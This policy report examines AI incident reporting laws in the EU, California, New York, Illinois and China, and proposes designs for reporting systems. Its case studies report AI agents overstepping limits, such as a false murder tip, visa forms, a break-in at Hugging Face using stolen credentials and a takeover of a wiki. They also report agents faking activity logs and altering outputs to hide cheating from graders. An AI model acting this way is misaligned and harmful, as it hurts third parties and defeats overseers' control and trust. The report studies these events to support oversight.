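The Philadelphia dates are the most reliable because they come from a police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). For the Australian and Google cases, the table uses intervals from TechRadar and from Fischer and Presta. TechRadar reports that Google confirmed the break-ins roughly four months after they happened, while Fischer and Presta write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public. Both can be right if Google learned of the break-ins around July.

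Accounts conflict on when the State Department forms were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a department official who dated 19 applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates all 20 to 2026, as Hoefer's account also suggests. If the official's dates are right, the department heard of the first applications about 14 months after they were filed, rather than about five.

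Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it claimed to have seen someone near the crime scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, its instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data but did not mention submitting forms. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators.

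In the Australian case, by contrast, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it told the government by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay in Philadelphia, but the Australian case also needed a faster decision to notify and a contact who would read the message. Companies can act faster when they choose to. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission on their July disclosures before making them public.

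Delay can also destroy evidence. Organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. A log that Australian officials kept for 90 days would have been due for deletion six days after OpenAI's email arrived.

### Agent identifiers and tamper-resistant logs

Attribution would be easier if agents carried identifiers, which are labels that connect an action to a particular agent and its operator. Digital signatures are more reliable than plain text labels, which are easy to fake. The operator gives the agent a secret key, the agent signs its requests with that key, and the receiving website checks each signature and records the identifier. If something goes wrong, the website's owner can ask the operator what the agent was doing. With such a system, Philadelphia police could have seen on the night the tip arrived that it came from an Anthropic test.

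Identifiers also help inside a company. Many of OpenAI's research agents used the same login for an internal service, and a log of a shared login shows that some agent acted but not which one. OpenAI removed that login from new research work after the July alerts. TechRadar recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential with narrow permissions, so that the company can revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

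But an identifier cannot attribute the actions of an agent that does not use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials belonging to real users, so a login record alone would have pointed to the wrong people. Someone running an open-weight model on private hardware can leave the identifier out. A website could refuse unsigned requests, but it would also turn away people using ordinary browsers. Even a valid identifier shows only the agent and its operator, not whether anyone ordered the action.

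Investigators need a record that the agent cannot rewrite. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used. The simplest protection is to store logs on a separate system that the agent cannot access. The organisation on the receiving end of the agent's actions should also keep its own log. TechRadar advises treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim to check.

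A further protection is to link the entries mathematically. The software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same result. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint changes, and so do all the later ones. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the operator regularly sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party. If someone later rewrote the earlier entries, the recalculated fingerprint would not match the outside party's copy.

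This method reveals changes to a recorded entry, but it cannot show that the original entry was true or complete, nor does it ensure that anyone reads the log. Detailed logs can contain medical records or trade secrets, so keeping them for longer makes a leak more harmful. Developers, cloud companies and other suppliers may each hold part of the record, which is why participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to cover notification and access to evidence. Those contracts don't help when an unknown person has run a downloaded model with logging switched off, because investigators then have only what the victim recorded.

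## What the law requires developers to report

In most of the 2026 incidents, the developer decided what to report, when and to whom. Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when an agent breaks out of its limits. But the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027.

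| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in the gravest cases | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
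| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |

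These deadlines generally start when a developer learns of an incident. Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after discovering it, so a 15-day limit would not have made the company report it any sooner. OpenAI's month of silence about the Australian Medicare portal breach would have exceeded that limit, but only if the breach met the applicable law's definition of a reportable incident.

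### The two duties in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a template for the reports and stated that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

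Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. The company that provides such a system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines in the table are outer limits. Suppose a hospital's triage software puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue and the patient dies. If the provider learns of the death on 1 March, it must report by 11 March, or earlier if it already thinks the software probably contributed. The two-day limit covers widespread infringements and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A compliance guide, *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, adds that a company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, and that its own investigation must not spoil the evidence for the authorities.

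The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early warning system that should let authorities spot harmful patterns. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reported that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including this duty, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The developer of a powerful model must already report serious incidents, but a company that builds a hiring tool on that model has no duty to do so under Article 73 until the postponed rules apply.

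Both articles rely on the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
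- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised because they have to build reporting procedures around them. The Act doesn't specify, for example, how much property damage is "serious".

"Without undue delay" is vague too. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show that they comply with the Act, sets firmer deadlines in its Safety and Security chapter. Developers that sign it commit to sending a first report within:

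- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. The Code's five-day category matters for the Hugging Face breach because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

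### The state laws in the US

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
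- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the first three kinds of incident require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until someone had been hurt. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

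Developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to Arnold and Llerena, a report needs to include little more than the date and a brief summary. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. They could reveal more than the incident reports, because many of the incidents in 2026 happened during developers' own research.

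Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the office publishes only anonymised totals once a year. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer had no incidents to report or failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

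New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. The shorter deadline will help with the rare event that qualifies, when a few days could matter a great deal, but it won't help with events that fall outside the definition.

### Penalties

California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that breaks the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

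The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the same limits for breaches of Article 73. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect a company of that size, though the company may care more about being publicly caught breaking the law.

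### The Hugging Face breach under state law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was killed or injured and the financial damage was limited. That rules out the first three categories of reportable incident in SB 53. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth category, deception, and found room for doubt about each of its conditions.

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to complete their task. This could count as deceiving the developer, or the agents may just have been using every means available to solve the problem. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it considerably easier to argue that they deceived the developer.

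The breach arguably also meets the condition about evaluations. It happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition is that the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far removed from an event that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. One could reasonably argue that the breach meets the condition, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both. However, these behaviours count only if they could contribute materially to harm on that scale, and a theft of test answers is weak evidence of that.

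California officials concluded that the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". METR published its evidence on the faked logs about two weeks later, but that evidence mainly concerns deception and would not necessarily have changed his answer. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

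That is a fair description of the law, but it does not answer Arnold and Llerena's main objection. A developer has to report an incident only if it can tell that the incident involved deception and revealed a greater catastrophic risk. Often nobody can tell without an investigation, and the report was supposed to give the authorities the information to start one.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The state can act even without a reportable incident, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

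The laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force in July, but they would probably have led to the same result because they share California's definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

### The Hugging Face breach under EU law

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the breach. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, partly because the breach may not have been a serious incident.

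None of the four harms in Article 3(49) fits well. Nobody died. Hugging Face is a platform for developers and it recovered, so the attack is hard to call an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Damage to property counts only if it is serious. Fundamental rights may be the closest fit, because the protection of personal data is one under EU law, but a lawyer would have to show that the breach led to an infringement of EU rules meant to protect those rights. Fischer and Presta report that the definition arguably does not cover the attack.

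The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models take a broader view and count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though the guidelines are not binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, also counts them. OpenAI connected its evaluation with Hugging Face on 20 July, so the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI briefed the Commission before announcing its role on 21 July. If that briefing counts as a first report, OpenAI met the deadline.

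The other dispute is whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, some legal experts argue that it applies only to models already on the market. This reading has good support in Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, the exclusion may fit only one of the two models involved, because Arnold and Llerena describe the second as unreleased but do not say this of the first, GPT-5.6 Sol.

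A Commission official offered a different interpretation in Punto Informatico, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. An exception in Article 2 may support this interpretation, because it keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. But OpenAI never intended to test its agents on the real Hugging Face, and the exception seems to have been written for companies that try out a product on real users.

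The Commission's reading makes sense as policy, because a company attacked by an agent suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, and the developer may run its unreleased models with fewer safeguards. It is weaker as an interpretation of the text, and Punto Informatico expects that it could lead to the first legal fights between the Commission and the developers. Even under this reading, the Act would presumably not cover a test agent that harms only people outside Europe, as in the Philadelphia case.

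### The Commission's requests for information

The duty to report under Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach. On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data.

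Early news coverage made the first set look larger than it was. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* connected the summer's incidents with requests to more than 30 companies, but according to Mondaq, those companies received the questions about copyright and training data. The Commission initially named no recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

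Under Article 91 of the Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A company that ignores it or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU.

Fischer and Presta report that the office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced the questions to journalists in Lisbon.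 She said both companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

In November, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that opening an investigation was also possible. The Commission was therefore still gathering facts and had not announced that either company had broken the law, though several reports, including those by Punto Informatico and by Fischer and Presta, call this process an investigation.

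Her complaint about the press also shows how much the authorities depend on other sources. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the AI companies, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

### The federal position in the US

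Federal law does little to fill the gap. The main anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Prosecutors can't easily use it against a developer, and it doesn't require anyone to report an agent's behaviour.

The White House has tried to create such a duty by demanding it. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip, the Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. This task force of senior officials, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, called notification a critical national security obligation and said it was not optional, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne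 zabójstwo*. But its statement did not specify a penalty for reporting late or cite a law that companies would break by staying silent. Companies may comply anyway, since few will want a public conflict with the White House.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The officials did not discuss any new laws or rules.

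The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published the ten voluntary practices from which the term "control incident" comes. The three practices on reporting recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The Hugging Face breach fits the agencies' definition of a control incident far better than it fits any of the statutory definitions, because the agencies' definition requires neither injury nor catastrophic risk.

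By 12 November, Michael was reporting progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They have some protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they set for hiring auditors, introducing internal controls and holding board reviews, but no deadline for reporting incidents.

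Congress has not filled the gap either. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill under which companies would evaluate advanced AI systems and collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Such data would help the government estimate what might go wrong, but would not replace prompt reports of actual incidents. A year later, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

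The federal system could nevertheless change what companies must report to the states. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. If Michael's team produces a standard that qualifies, developers could meet California's requirement by following it. This would spare companies duplicate reports and, depending on how the team defines an incident, could cover incidents that SB 53 leaves out.

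### China and other countries

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. This duty would not clearly cover an agent that broke into another company's systems without producing illegal content.

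China's general cybersecurity rules could still bring such a case to the government's attention. Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report a significant security incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than those in the EU or California. But the organisation whose network is affected has to make the report, and it may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

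The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 24 countries. It assesses them on 22 indicators in six dimensions, including institutions and organisation, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. The conference, an international organisation based in China, published the report in November. The team, mainly from research institutions in Beijing, used public information available up to 31 August 2026 and did not intend the results as a ranking.

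Fewer than 30% of the countries, seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for the indicator that covers reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most countries did better on institutions, so many have a body that could receive reports but not yet a dependable way of getting them. The study also found particular weaknesses in emergency response and in warning other countries about risks, both of which matter when an agent in one country attacks a company in another.

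The indicator measures whether a country has reporting arrangements, so it can make countries look better prepared than they are. California has had a reporting law, an office to receive reports and a fixed deadline throughout 2026, but there was no reporting duty for state officials to enforce when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

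## How to design a reporting system that people use and learn from

California could have made the Hugging Face breach reportable by setting a lower threshold in SB 53, but the state would then also have had to read reports of many less important events. Most features of a reporting system involve a similar trade-off. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* divides the design into seven choices: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must have happened, how the rules are enforced, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

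Designers of a reporting system should choose its goal first, because people need reports for different purposes. The same paper lists four: preventing repeat failures, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. An insurer needs consistent counts from many companies but little detail about each case. A form that suits the insurer may be useless to an engineer, who needs a full account of one case to prevent a repeat.

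### Thresholds and the cost of reading reports

A high reporting threshold keeps the number of reports small but misses warnings before a serious incident, such as those OpenAI had before the Hugging Face breach. Lowering it would catch those warnings, but also a lot of noise. Anthropic, for example, had to sift through millions of transcripts to find four serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues expect the balance between sensitivity and overload to become harder to keep as AI systems and their monitors grow.

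The workload created by a low reporting threshold depends heavily on how long each report takes to read. Suppose developers send 20,000 reports a year to an office whose ten analysts each work 1,600 hours, or 16,000 in total. If a first reading takes two hours, the office needs 40,000 hours, two and a half times what it has. If a short standard form cuts the reading to ten minutes, the office needs about 3,300 hours and can spend the rest on cases that look serious. This sorting by urgency, called triage, works only if the developer has kept the evidence, because a ten-minute form leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know.

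*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Newsom, describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It recommends that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures, such as computing power, as well as its numerical value. It also points out that existing regulators could use their current powers to act on some of the reported risks. For example, a report about a chatbot's medical advice could go to a health regulator, so the state would not have to pay for a new agency for every kind of harm.

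### Ten incidents against eight criteria

Legislators usually write thresholds without trying them on real cases. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, did try, using the law as it stood in April 2026. They designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and AI. From 27 possible criteria they chose eight, which an assessor applies in order:

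1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the event share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is that harm on a scale of one to five?
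6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An event that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt yet. So does an event that crosses borders and has a severity of at least four. Events with lesser warning signs go to "alert", and all others go to "discard".

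The researchers applied the procedure to ten documented incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change. The result was "escalate" for five incidents, "alert" for two and "discard" for three. The procedure worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code.

It had more trouble with harms that build up from many small events. Users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One image might score two or three for severity, so an assessor who scored each image separately would never escalate. Grouping the images under the fourth criterion solved that problem, and Gomez and colleagues report that the group then passed the severity test. They also report that the group never reached level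 four in any single category of harm on their written scale, because the scale doesn't describe distress or lost dignity well. These results are hard to reconcile unless the assessors also relied on their own judgement, and in that case another team might have decided differently.

Selecting cases by whether AI caused the harm can leave out useful ones. In one discarded case, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The case was excluded because the AI had not caused the attack, but a reporting system should surely help people learn from a failure to pass on a credible warning.

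Gomez and colleagues also trace several of these problems to existing laws, which mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next, while the people who see the harm may know nothing about the model. The researchers therefore want a short list of events that developers must report immediately, as countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. For other events, they point to the EU's rules for financial firms, which set several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption. Those rules also require firms to combine incidents with the same cause.

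Some harms are hard to report as incidents because they have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Requiring a report for every such case would trigger reports constantly, but ignoring these cases would miss a large problem. Banks deal with fraud by setting a tolerance, a level of losses above which they must act. If AI developers did the same, a rise from 0.07% to 0.1%, which would put more than 200,000 additional people at risk, would trigger a report even if no single conversation stood out. Developers would first have to agree on what to count and then measure it continuously, which they do not yet do.

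The study has a small sample, and its results depend on judgement calls. It also used only incidents that had already attracted attention, so it is a reasonable test of whether a procedure misses important events, but it cannot show how many trivial ones the procedure would let through. A trial on a month of ordinary alerts from one developer would show this.

### Why near misses are worth collecting

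Serious accidents are too rare to show whether safety is improving. If accidents happen independently, a yearly count that averages n typically varies by about √n through chance. Suppose an industry has four accidents one year and eight the next. Chance alone commonly produces a difference of about √(4 + 8), or 3.5, so it could easily explain the increase of four. Suppose the industry also records 100 near misses for every accident, and these rise from 400 to 800. Chance would commonly produce a difference of about √1,200, or 35, so the increase of 400 is almost certainly real.

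A rise in the number of reports could mislead, because people may have become more willing to report. Near misses also predict accidents only if both have the same causes. But each report describes what happened, and sometimes a single report is enough to learn from.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

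The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting unsafe events in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report anything they think was unsafe. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender with questions. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of having reported.

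The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. When it learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar records, it waives the penalty if the person reported the violation within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no violation on record from the previous five years, among other conditions. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore has a personal reason to report it quickly.

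The aviation industry also benefits from the reports. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to organisations that can fix them, publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and keeps a searchable public database of anonymised reports. It cannot order anyone to make a repair, which is one drawback of sending reports to a body that reporters need not fear.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require developers to report them, although aviation, industrial safety and banking all have arrangements for reporting near misses. Copying ASRS would be hard because anonymity is much harder to preserve among a few developers than among hundreds of thousands of pilots. Anyone who read an anonymised account of agents breaking into a model-sharing platform in July 2026 would know which company had sent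 it. It is easier to copy the separation between the body that receives reports and the body that enforces the rules. California already separates these roles to some extent, whereas the EU's AI Office does both jobs.

### Candour and accountability

A frank report helps other companies avoid the same failure, but injured people's lawyers can also use it to learn what the company did wrong. The company's own lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. The European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that may not reassure them much, because a claimant could still try to use the facts in the report.

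A safe harbour is a rule that protects people who report in good faith from some legal consequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers who join voluntarily pay a deposit in advance and get it back gradually as long as they participate in good faith. For example, a company might deposit $50 million and recover $10 million a year. The deposit gives developers a reason to keep reporting after the publicity has faded, but it has to be large compared with the harm an embarrassing disclosure would do them.

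A badly designed safe harbour would protect negligence. Suppose a developer ignores three internal warnings, its agent then destroys a hospital's records, and the developer reports the incident the next morning. If the report gives the developer full immunity, the hospital bears the loss, and other developers learn that reporting promptly costs less than building proper safeguards. Keeping reports secret could make this worse, because the hospital might never learn about the warnings.

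A narrower rule avoids most of this problem. It could bar claimants from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could also, as in aviation, exclude deliberate violations and events that caused serious harm from protection. The rule would then mainly protect reports of near misses, where there is seldom anyone to compensate and the event matters mainly for what others can learn from it. Companies would still have some reason to hold back information, since claimants can use a report to find other evidence. We don't know how much protection it takes to change companies' behaviour, which is a good reason to try a safe harbour on a small scale first.

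### People who can report

Developers have most of the evidence about their own models, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Other reporters are needed even with automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that laws aimed at the largest developers leave out much of the risk. Their October memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University responds to New York's RAISE Act. The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what an agent built on it can do, so they would also consider the agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that AI models running on local computers could power a worm,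 a program that spreads by itself from device to device. The models' developers would see none of this. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy a model.

That would bring in many small companies without lawyers or safety teams, so the memo calls for tools that make reporting cheaper, common standards for reports, and strict rules for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. A five-person company that makes agents is unlikely to fill in a 40-page form about a failure that nobody else noticed.

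Users and outside researchers also need a way to report incidents. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but under the same narrow definition that applies to developers' reports. Researchers may also break a model's terms of use by deliberately making it fail. Partly for this reason, Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours for outside evaluators. A researcher who finds that an assistant leaks other people's messages could then report it without risking a lawsuit, provided the researcher did not keep or publish the messages.

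Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the complainant has no right to a particular outcome. Article 89 lets a company that builds on another company's general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer.

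Employees may know about failures that neither customers nor researchers can see. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel that lets them answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. All of these EU channels are for reporting breaches of the law, so an employee who sees an alarming but lawful near miss may have no obvious place to report it.

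SB 53 protects a narrower group, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send them monthly updates on the company's response. The updates matter because people stop reporting when they never hear back.

### OpenAI's reports below the legal threshold

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). After Reuters revealed the episode in September, the company said that it was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that a breach with security consequences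 for a third party differs from what looked to OpenAI like a research finding, but the wiki did not belong to OpenAI.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers model behaviour that the developers did not intend, whether or not the law requires anyone to report it. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, as the Hugging Face breach would have. The company may publish an initial notice while it investigates, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. An employee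 whose case is turned down can appeal to senior leadership.

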